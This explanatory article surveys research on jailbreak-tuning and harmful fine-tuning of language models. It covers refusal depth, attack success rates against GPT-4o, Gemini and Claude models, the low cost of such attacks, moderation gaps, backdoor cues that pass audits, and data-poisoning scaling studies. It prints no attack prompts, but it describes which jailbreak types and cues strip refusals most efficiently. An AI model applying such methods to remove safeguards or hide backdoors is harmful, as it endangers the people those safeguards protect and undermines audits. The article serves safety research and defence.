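# Jailbreak-tuning: how brief fine-tuning removes a language model's safeguards

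## Fine-tuning and safeguards: what was known before jailbreak-tuning

Jailbreak-tuning combines two older techniques to remove the safeguards of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, which changes the model itself. In jailbreak-tuning, someone fine-tunes a model to comply with one particular jailbreak or cue, and the model then complies with harmful requests of nearly every kind. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, first reported the technique in 2024. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) gave the full account in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. By then researchers had studied both jailbreaks and fine-tuning for some time, and their findings explain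 much of why the combination works.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In the process, its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, come to encode information about subjects such as chemistry, programming and law. At this stage, the model does not consistently refuse any kind of request.

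The habit of refusing comes from a second round of training. Developers may show the model sample answers to imitate, reward the answers that human raters prefer, or have an AI system judge answers against written principles. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on where refusals arise inside a model, lists all of these as common methods. Companies may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, but the trained habit of refusing is the main safeguard inside the model.

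That habit can depend largely on the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests and found that 96.1 percent of its answers opened with one of two stock phrases. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When they forced its answers to begin with the opening words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The model had learned in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. Consistent with this, the two versions' predictions on harmful answers differed most over the first few tokens and were much the same further in.

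### What further training does to refusals

Fine-tuning works by the same machinery that put the refusals there. Each example pairs a prompt *u* with a desired answer *a*, and training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the desired answers more probable:

minimise, over Δθ, the sum of −log p(a | u; θ + Δθ) across all examples.

No term in that expression protects what the model learned earlier. If the examples pull against refusing, or merely pull elsewhere, refusals can go.

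Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model's safeguards. For under 20 cents, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had just opened to customers for fine-tuning, on ten harmful questions with harmful answers. GPT-4 then judged the model's answers to 330 other requests across 11 categories of prohibited use. The share that received the worst rating rose from 1.8 percent before fine-tuning to 88.8 percent afterwards. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with ten examples and to 80 percent with a hundred.

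The same team found that a customer could weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of worst-rated answers from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. For Llama-2, the same data raised the share from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. These effects were much smaller than those of fine-tuning on openly harmful examples.

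A policy brief on these experiments from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) concluded that the fine-tuning had removed the guardrails over existing behaviours more than it had added new ones. Ten examples are too few to teach a model to write malware; the knowledge needed to do so comes from pretraining, and brief fine-tuning leaves most of it in place.

Shallow refusals help explain why fine-tuning removes safeguards so quickly. When Qi, Panda and colleagues followed a harmful fine-tuning run on Llama-2 step by step, the model's predictions shifted most at the start of its answers, and a few updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation. A stock refusal is nearly the same string whatever the request, so a model can learn it without connecting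 it to much else. In the paper's experiments, models learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary fixed sentence. Refusals that addressed the specific request behaved differently in training and survived later fine-tuning better.

However, further harmless training raised the rate of harmful answers from 11 percent to 70 percent in a Mistral model taught with these more natural refusals. Stock phrasing is probably only part of the problem. Refusals also appear to depend on a small part of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* cites a finding that the regions critical to safety make up around 3 percent of a model's weights. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against assuming that such results apply to untested models, or treating safety as a filter added to an otherwise separate system.

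### Who holds the weights

Everything so far applies to any model that someone can fine-tune. What anyone can do about it depends on who holds the weights.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result but never a copy. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes this procedure for three models in its GPT-4.1 family. The provider can therefore screen the examples, test the finished model, monitor its use and, if need be, withdraw it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the first three of these as the existing approaches to detection. Microsoft, for instance, stops a training job if it finds harmful content above a set severity in the data, and it tests the resulting model for harmful responses before a customer can deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*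 documentation, the company runs checks on all fine-tuned models.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer loses all of these chances. The person doing the fine-tuning picks the data and runs the job on private hardware, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that developers then cannot enforce a defence during or after fine-tuning. Any resistance has to be built into the weights before release, which researchers have tried to do.

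Moderation, meaning a provider's checks on submitted data and on the fine-tuned model, is therefore a safeguard only for fine-tuning services. When OpenAI launched its service in August 2023, it promised in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* to pass training data through its standard moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4. As far as Qi, Zeng and colleagues could tell, none of their experiments triggered this moderation. Better screening was clearly possible, since OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of their 100 harmful questions and 21 of the answers, while the GPT-4 judge built for their study caught all 100 examples. But screening for harmful content would not catch a dataset like Alpaca, which has no such content and also weakened refusals.

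Testing the finished model can also miss unsafe behaviour. The team built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. On the ordinary test, without the cue, 4.2 percent of the model's answers received the worst rating, so an auditor who did not know the cue would have had little reason to worry. With the cue, 63.3 percent of answers received that rating.

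Some providers then added moderation to their fine-tuning services. Of the services that Murphy and colleagues later used, OpenAI's and Amazon's Bedrock screened fine-tuning for harm, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Screening can still miss data poisoning, in which some harmful examples are mixed into otherwise harmless training data. A stricter screen catches more of these examples but also rejects more legitimate customers. The 2023 results came from older models with weaker checks or open-weight models with none, so they could not show how much protection moderation gave or how vulnerable the newer commercial models were.

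### Why jailbreak prompts work

A jailbreak prompt does not change a model's weights. It works because safety training never covers everything the model can do. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why safety training falls short.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. A prompt can make refusal go against the model's training to be helpful, or make it an unlikely continuation of the text. The conflict comes partly from the training objective itself. The objective used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained version, so any gain in safety has to outweigh the penalty for departing from ordinary text prediction.

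The other reason is mismatched generalization, which occurs when a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model may be able to interpret a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret requests in a certain text encoding, so it answered almost none of the harmful ones. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with about a third of the harmful requests.

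Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing attacks based on them. For each of 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. Claude refused every attack that relied on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks worked on it. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence was indirect, because they had no access to either model's weights or training data. Murphy and colleagues later sorted their own jailbreaks by the same two categories.

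### Willingness, ability and the harmfulness score

A model that does not refuse may still give a useless answer. An earlier paper had reported a 43 percent success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 simply by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but it counted only whether the model was willing to answer, not whether it was able to answer well. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

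Two experiments tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable, while holding their willingness to answer fixed. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model trained to have no safeguards, so any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. The second applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

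Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics and biology, applied jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers that came out were right. Their jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is gone:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / accuracy before.

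Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 93.9 percent on school mathematics. The most damaging jailbreak, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, cut that accuracy by about 91 percent, to roughly 8 percent. Other jailbreaks had almost no effect on accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusals away also had almost no effect, which is one reason to take fine-tuning more seriously than a clever prompt.

That contrast has narrowed. Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced performance no less in larger Llama models than in smaller ones, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger Anthropic models lost less. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost 7.7 percent. The choice of jailbreaks may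 explain some of the disagreement, because 19 of the 28 put the request into a cipher, and stronger models are better at deciphering. Performance still fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall. The loss therefore can't be counted on and has to be measured for each jailbreak and model.

The measure that most work on jailbreak-tuning uses comes from Souly and colleagues. It is the StrongREJECT score, hereafter the harmfulness score. A language model acting as judge reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0). It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. Then

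score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

If an answer does not refuse and is rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness, the ratings rescale to 0.75 and 1, and the score is their average, 0.875. Using the original ratings, the same calculation is (4 + 5 − 2) / 8. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains, and so does an answer that does not refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales.

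StrongREJECT's scores differed from human ratings by 0.077 on average across 1,361 answers, with little bias in either direction. Searching answers for refusal wording overstated jailbreak success by 0.484. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a later comparison of six evaluators, also found StrongREJECT consistently strong, and suggested this was because it judges refusal separately from quality.

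A score near 1 shows that a model has stopped refusing and answers in detail, but not that it could help with something truly difficult. A convincing answer can score highly even if it is wrong, and the judge is instructed to favour the higher rating when in doubt (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026, reproduces the instructions). Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. Because of these limits, Hossain and colleagues pair the score with a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and their main comparisons include only altered models that lose no more than a tenth of their original result on it.

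## The jailbreak-tuning experiments of 2024 and 2025

### The first report on GPT-4o

FAR.AI published its first results on jailbreak-tuning in October 2024. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, then the most capable model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, on harmful requests with a known jailbreak attached. Before fine-tuning, the jailbreak rarely worked, and GPT-4o refused 94.6 percent of the requests. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples containing the same jailbreak, it refused as few as 3.6 percent, and its harmfulness score rose from 0.03 to 0.77. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) recall having the idea in the morning, building it in the afternoon and getting harmful answers by evening.

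The refusal rate of 3.6 percent is the lowest from the runs that included harmful examples, where rates went as high as 19.6 percent. It comes from one saved version of the model, and two versions saved later in the same run refused 8.9 and 10.7 percent of requests. The test had only about 50 requests, so the gap between 3.6 and 8.9 percent amounts to roughly three answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless text alone also lowered its refusal rate, from 94.6 percent to between 75.5 and 80.4 percent, so most of the fall came from the harmful examples.

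To test whether the jailbreak itself mattered, the team fine-tuned GPT-4 on the same harmful questions and answers with the jailbreak and without it (ordinary harmful fine-tuning). The jailbreak-tuned model's refusal rate was 35 to 62 percentage points lower, depending on the run.

The researchers also tested each model with the other's prompts. When they added the jailbreak to requests for the model given ordinary harmful fine-tuning, it refused less often than before, but still much more often than the jailbreak-tuned model did. When they left the jailbreak out of requests for the jailbreak-tuned model, it went back to refusing most of them, so the jailbreak was also working as a backdoor.

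That raised the possibility that any fixed cue would do, and that the jailbreak's content was irrelevant. In a preliminary experiment on GPT-4, the team varied what they attached to the harmful examples, and used so few of these examples that ordinary harmful fine-tuning barely worked. Bowen and colleagues measured the following at the end of training:

| Added to the harmful examples | Requests refused | Harmfulness score |
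|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary harmful fine-tuning) | 89.5% | 0.05 |
| A cue that is not a jailbreak | 68.6% | 0.25 |
| A jailbreak that asks for answers in cipher | 40.4% | 0.24 |
| A jailbreak in plain language | 48.1% | 0.39 |
| An instruction that does not resemble most jailbreaks | 30.8% | 0.49 |

A cue alone accounts for part of the effect, and both jailbreaks reduced refusals further. However, the most damaging addition, shown in the last row, does not work as a jailbreak when used only as a prompt. The cipher jailbreak produced fewer refusals than the plain-language jailbreak but scored much lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing.

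### The design of the 2025 experiments

Bowen and colleagues based their comparison with ordinary harmful fine-tuning on GPT-4 and called for tests on more models and more jailbreaks. Murphy and colleagues published such tests in July 2025. Their main experiments covered seven closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They ran fewer tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the cost. They used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for experiments on the amount of training.

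Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the scores describe an earlier generation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude 3 Haiku's retirement date as 20 April 2026, and an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026) dates GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026.

The team compared each model in up to three states: untuned, after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and after jailbreak-tuning. They tested the first two with and without jailbreaks in the prompt. For jailbreak-tuned models, they added the same jailbreak or cue to the test requests as to the harmful training examples. This design separates the effect of a jailbreak in the prompt from its effect in training.

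They tried four kinds of addition, each in several versions. Two were types of jailbreak that Wei and colleagues had described. Competing-objectives jailbreaks exploit the model's training to be helpful, while mismatched-generalization jailbreaks here asked for answers in a cipher or in a language with little training data. The other two kinds, which were not jailbreaks, were cues unrelated to the answer and harmless instructions about its style.

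The team then tested every model on the 60 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, which fall into six categories of harm, including non-violent crime such as fraud, vandalism and cybercrime. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The team was able to jailbreak-tune all seven closed models despite moderation.

### How harmful the models became

Jailbreak-tuning with a competing-objectives jailbreak scored about 0.8 or more on nearly every model. No other method came as consistently close to the maximum. Murphy and colleagues write in one place that it had the highest score on every model and in another that it had the highest score on nearly every model. Their statistical ranking fits the more cautious claim. They found with 95 percent confidence that it was the most effective method on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but could place it only among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and the top three on Gemini 1.5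 Flash.

The same jailbreaks generally had limited effect as prompts on untuned models. They worked better after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but less well than with full jailbreak-tuning. The 2024 experiment had found the same pattern in GPT-4. The comparison has no result for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, because moderation blocked it.

The team also tried six stronger jailbreaks from other researchers, to check that it had not picked weak prompts. All six scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The test probably understates their strength, because the team ran each one only once and some are meant to be repeated until an attempt succeeds.

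Jailbreak-tuned GPT-4 also scored significantly higher on a second set of harmful requests than either of two GPT-4 models that Halawi and colleagues had covertly fine-tuned in 2024 using an earlier method.

Scores often varied less among jailbreak-tuned models than among models given ordinary harmful fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues do not know why. The scale may be partly responsible, because several models scored near its maximum of 1, where the cap hides differences between them.

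On the small open models, as few as ten harmful examples were enough to remove refusals almost entirely, though the result also depended on how heavily the team trained the model. With enough data and training, ordinary harmful fine-tuning made the models about as harmful as jailbreak-tuning did, and with very little, neither method had much effect. Between these extremes, the main advantage of jailbreak-tuning with competing-objectives jailbreaks was that it removed refusals with less data or less training. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone had a limited effect.

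Fine-tuning a closed model cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours, and fine-tuning an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on high-end graphics processors. Neither money nor computing time is much of an obstacle for someone with access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service.

### Cues and the link to jailbreak prompts

Murphy and colleagues found that a backdoor cue can make a model's harmful behaviour worse, whereas researchers had mostly thought of backdoors as a way to hide it. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a harmfulness score of about 0.35. When the team paired the same kind of harmful examples with an innocent instruction about style, the score rose to 0.7 or more. Cues that contained no instruction to change the answer also raised scores on some models.

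With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, sometimes the cue produced the more harmful model, and sometimes ordinary harmful fine-tuning did. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how strong the model is. Two small models are too few to test this hypothesis, particularly as they differ from GPT-4o in many ways besides strength. The paper also cites GPT-4 in support, but its GPT-4 figures are those Bowen and colleagues reported in 2024, so they do not count as a replication.

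For actual jailbreaks, there was a clearer pattern. A jailbreak that scored higher as a prompt on the untuned model tended to score higher in jailbreak-tuning too. The correlation was positive across the models tested, and it remained when the team left out every jailbreak that had scored zero as a prompt. (A zero says little about strength, because a jailbreak that nearly works and one that is hopeless both get it.)

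If the link holds up, research on prompts could help research on fine-tuning, and vice versa. Testing a prompt is much cheaper than running a fine-tuning job, so a developer could use prompt tests to decide which weaknesses to train against first. Murphy and colleagues caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts. There are also clear exceptions, which a developer who screened only for strong jailbreak prompts would miss. The style instructions do not work as jailbreak prompts at all, yet they doubled GPT-4o's score in fine-tuning. The most damaging addition in the 2024 experiment on GPT-4 was also harmless as a prompt.

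### Why one susceptibility might carry over to many harms

A jailbreak-tuned model answers harmful requests on nearly every topic tested, so long as the jailbreak or cue is present. The best evidence on individual requests comes from *Illusory Safety*, an interim report published in February 2025 by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. They jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, the reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The highest harmfulness score among the four models was 0.06 before fine-tuning, and all four scored above 0.8 afterwards.

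They then looked for requests that the R1 model refused under all of the more than 30 versions of the attack, and found none. The request it refused most often still got an answer seven times, and the next got an answer 15 times. The other models behaved similarly. Not every version of the attack unlocked every topic, however, and seven answers from more than 30 versions is a low rate.

Murphy and colleagues write that they have no complete explanation for why learning to comply with one jailbreak has such wide effects. The main hypothesis, proposed by Bowen and colleagues in 2024, is that a cue concentrates the training on a single point in the model's safeguards. In ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the examples share little besides a harmful question and a compliant answer. When they all carry the same cue, the model can make every compliant answer more probable by learning one association,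 between the cue and compliance. A jailbreak may work better than an arbitrary cue because the safeguards are already weak at that point.

This could explain why the training is efficient, but not why the association would spread beyond the topics in the training examples. Research on how models represent refusal offers a possible reason. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers compare the states that precede refusals with those that precede normal answers, and call the average difference a refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the direction for harmful requests was much the same whatever task the request involved. Suppressing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent. If refusals of fraud and refusals of violence depend on much the same direction,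 training that suppresses it for some harms could suppress it for all.

Models probably have more than one direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several directions for different kinds of refusal. Many of these directions share a core of features, while other features are specific to one kind. But pushing the model along any of the directions had much the same effect on how often it refused. A shared core would be enough for the hypothesis about jailbreak-tuning.

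In a related finding, models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to the weakening of internal structures that support good behaviour in several domains at once. Weakening alone does not easily explain what Bowen and colleagues saw in GPT-4, which still refused most requests when the jailbreak was absent. If fine-tuning had simply worn down a shared refusal mechanism, the model should have complied with or without the jailbreak. More likely, the mechanism survives and the model learns to bypass it when the jailbreak is present. Confirming this would require measuring the internal states of a jailbreak-tuned model with and without the jailbreak.

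### Whether the models keep their abilities

A model that complies with every request is less dangerous if fine-tuning has also made it less capable. Murphy and colleagues therefore gave four OpenAI models part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Jailbreak-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about as well as the untuned models. GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy, but it did after every kind of fine-tuning, so the jailbreaks were probably not the cause. In all four models, jailbreak-tuning preserved accuracy at least as well as ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

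This is reasonable evidence that jailbreak-tuning need not cause a large loss of general knowledge, but the test would not detect a small one. The team used 570 questions, ten per subject, which leaves a margin of error of three or four percentage points on each score. They did not report results of this test for the Google and Anthropic models, and they left out one of the cipher jailbreaks because they could not score its answers reliably. One would most expect a loss with ciphers and less common languages. In the main experiments, models tuned with these often scored much lower on harmfulness than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because their answers were worse.

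High harmfulness scores can also hide serious damage to a model's abilities. The February 2025 report by Murphy and colleagues describes a version of R1 that scored above 0.93 and refused only 1.7 percent of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the quality of its answers had dropped significantly. They instead reported results for a lower-scoring version, after reading its answers to check that they were generally detailed. When Hossain and colleagues chose training settings for Qwen3-8B purely to maximise the harmfulness score, one form of fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy on a harder version of MMLU from 59 to 18 percent.

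Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct or complete. Neither the harmfulness score nor a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge measures how much help a jailbreak-tuned model could give. This is hard to fix because researchers cannot try out harmful instructions in the real world, and a public set of verified answers to dangerous questions could itself serve as a manual. A later FAR.AI project, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, partly addresses this problem by measuring a model's accuracy alongside its compliance once its safeguards are gone.

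The harmful examples in the main experiments also came from a single dataset, and only the comparison with Halawi and colleagues' models used a second. Both datasets consist of harmful questions with written answers. Murphy and colleagues did not test agents, systems in which a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. An agent that has lost its safeguards could carry out a harmful task itself, but it would have to stay competent from one step to the next, which scores for single answers don't measure.

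## Larger, newer and defended models: tests from 2024 to 2026

Murphy and colleagues warn that recent models appear to be growing more vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks, and related papers give similar warnings about larger models. Three claims tend to be conflated: that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster from the same poisoned data, that newer models are more vulnerable than the models they replace, and that a larger model is more dangerous once its safeguards are gone because it knows more. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot in strength.

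### Model size and the speed of learning

The 2024 paper that first reported jailbreak-tuning was mainly about model size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues later moved the jailbreak-tuning material into a separate paper and retitled the rest *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). In that version, they fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from 8 series, including several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models ranged in size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (weights). These runs used no jailbreaks, so they test data poisoning in general and are only indirect evidence about jailbreak-tuning.

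The team ran three data-poisoning experiments. The bad examples were compliant answers to harmful requests, commentary hostile to Joe Biden, or insecure code that appeared only with a certain cue. For each model, the researchers took the score after fine-tuning and subtracted the score before it, which gave the amount of bad behaviour the model had learned. They then fitted a regression:

learned score = α_s + β log N + an adjustment for the share of poisoned data.

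Here N is the number of parameters and α_s is a separate baseline for each model series *s*. With separate baselines, β depends only on comparisons between smaller and larger models of the same series, so a general difference between, say, Llama and Qwen is not counted as an effect of size. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

The results below show the models after five passes through the training data. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference.

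| Behaviour | β | p-value | Implied effect of a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.055 |

Bowen and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm. The last column assumes a natural logarithm, the usual meaning of "log" in statistics. Multiplying N by ten then adds about 2.30 to log N, and 2.30 × 0.063 is about 0.145. If they used base 10, a tenfold increase in N would add only 0.063.

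If the logarithm is natural, a 70-billion-parameter model would score about 0.145 higher for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a 7-billion-parameter model of the same series. That difference is real but not huge, and it is smaller than the effect of adding a harmless style instruction to GPT-4o's training examples in the 2025 experiments. The figures for bias and code are smaller than they look because those scores run from −1 to 1.

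The trend for harmful answers was statistically significant after every pass. The trend for political bias became significant only after the fourth pass, and the trend for insecure code was not significant after any pass.

Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2, by contrast, learned less from the fine-tuning. The researchers singled out this series only after seeing its results, so they used a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After the correction, they estimated the probability that the downward trend was real at 96 percent for harmful answers and above 99.9 percent for political bias, but only 64 percent for insecure code.

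They offer two explanations for the reversal in Gemma 2. It may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Or the small versions may be unusually weak, rather than the large ones unusually robust, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Both could be true if distillation weakened the small model. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is significant for all three behaviours after nearly every pass, though removing the only series that goes against the trend was bound to strengthen it.

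Bowen and colleagues suggest that size may matter because larger models need fewer examples to learn anything, or because fine-tuning removes their safety training more easily. If the second explanation is right, size should matter more for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour, but the team did not test this.

Some of the slope in the 2024 study may also reflect better writing rather than a faster loss of refusals, because the score rewards specific and convincing answers and larger models write better ones. Hossain and colleagues later found that, across a range of harmful attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84. The two models refused about equally often (12 and 10 percent of the time), but the smaller one gave worse answers.

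Earlier evidence on size was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned three sizes of a model called Tk-Instruct. In one experiment, they taught it to treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. The 3-billion-parameter model misjudged negative texts more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model was no worse than the 3-billion one, but only because both were wrong nearly 100 percent of the time.

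In their other experiment, Wan and colleagues taught the models to fail at any task that mentioned the phrase. This time the largest model's scores fell the least, by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. The effect of size apparently depends on what the poisoned data trains a model to do. But they tested only three sizes from a single series and gave no error bars, so they could not show much about the general trend. The 2024 team ran a larger study for this reason.

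### The same number of poisoned documents at every size

A study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute seems at first to contradict the 2024 result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a cue. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models but only 0.00016 percent for the largest.

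Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, whereas Souly, Rando and colleagues gave larger models more clean data, as developers do in practice. If clean data dilutes the poison, a larger model must be more sensitive to each poisoned document to be affected as much as a smaller one. The 2025 team therefore concludes that its results are consistent with those from 2024.

That argument holds only if clean data dilutes the poison, and in these experiments it hardly did. When the team kept model size fixed and halved or doubled the amount of clean text, the attack worked about as well. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a cue, and increasing the other data a hundredfold made little difference. The larger models may therefore have been only slightly more sensitive than the smaller ones, or no more sensitive at all. The fine-tuning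 tests cannot show whether larger models are more sensitive, because they varied the amount of data but not the size of the model.

The 2025 study better supports the narrower claim that a larger model does not need more poisoned examples than a smaller one. Measuring the danger by the percentage of training data that is poisoned will therefore underestimate it for large models.

### Newer models

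The claim that newer models are more vulnerable rests on very few comparisons. The closed models that Murphy and colleagues tested include three pairs of an older model and its successor: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini; and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning, nearly all of them scored 0.8 or more, which leaves little room for a newer model to do worse.

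The Gemini pair gives the clearest support. When most of the training data was harmless, Gemini 2.0 Flash became much more harmful than its predecessor. Switching to only harmful data raised the older model's score by around 0.5 but the newer model's by just 0.1 to 0.2, probably because the newer model was already near the maximum. The older model learned the behaviour more slowly, so its score had more room to rise with extra harmful examples.

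But even before any fine-tuning, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the model most vulnerable to the strong jailbreak prompts that the team borrowed from other researchers. It may simply have had weak safeguards for its generation. Google and OpenAI do not disclose the sizes of these models, so an effect of size could also be mistaken for an effect of age.

Two versions of Llama with the same number of parameters allow a cleaner comparison. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and the later Llama 3.3 70B on harmful examples without jailbreaks. Before fine-tuning, the older model complied with 39 percent of requests about biological weapons and the newer one with 18 percent. Afterwards, they complied with 81 and 78 percent, respectively. The newer model ended slightly more compliant than the older one on chemical weapons and slightly less compliant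 on cyberattacks. It had started with better safeguards, but fine-tuning removed that advantage. This is only one pair of models from one developer, but it is evidence against a general rule that newer models are easier to corrupt.

Newer models will probably be more vulnerable in one respect, because attacks that use ciphers require a model that can learn the cipher. Gemini 1.5 Pro apparently could not learn one of the ciphers that Murphy and colleagues tried, and in earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 learned a cipher that GPT-3.5 could not. Murphy and colleagues expect attacks that use ciphers or less common languages to become a greater threat as models get better at both. This would happen because the models are more capable, not because their refusals are easier to remove.

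### Danger after the safeguards are gone

Even if every model lost its safeguards equally easily, a more capable model would be more dangerous without them. Dombrowski and colleagues, all at FAR.AI, tried to measure this by multiplying two numbers. One is accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions chosen as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The other is the share of openly harmful requests that the model complies with:

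effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. For Llama models and biological weapons, ordinary harmful fine-tuning had these effects:

| Parameters | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
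| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
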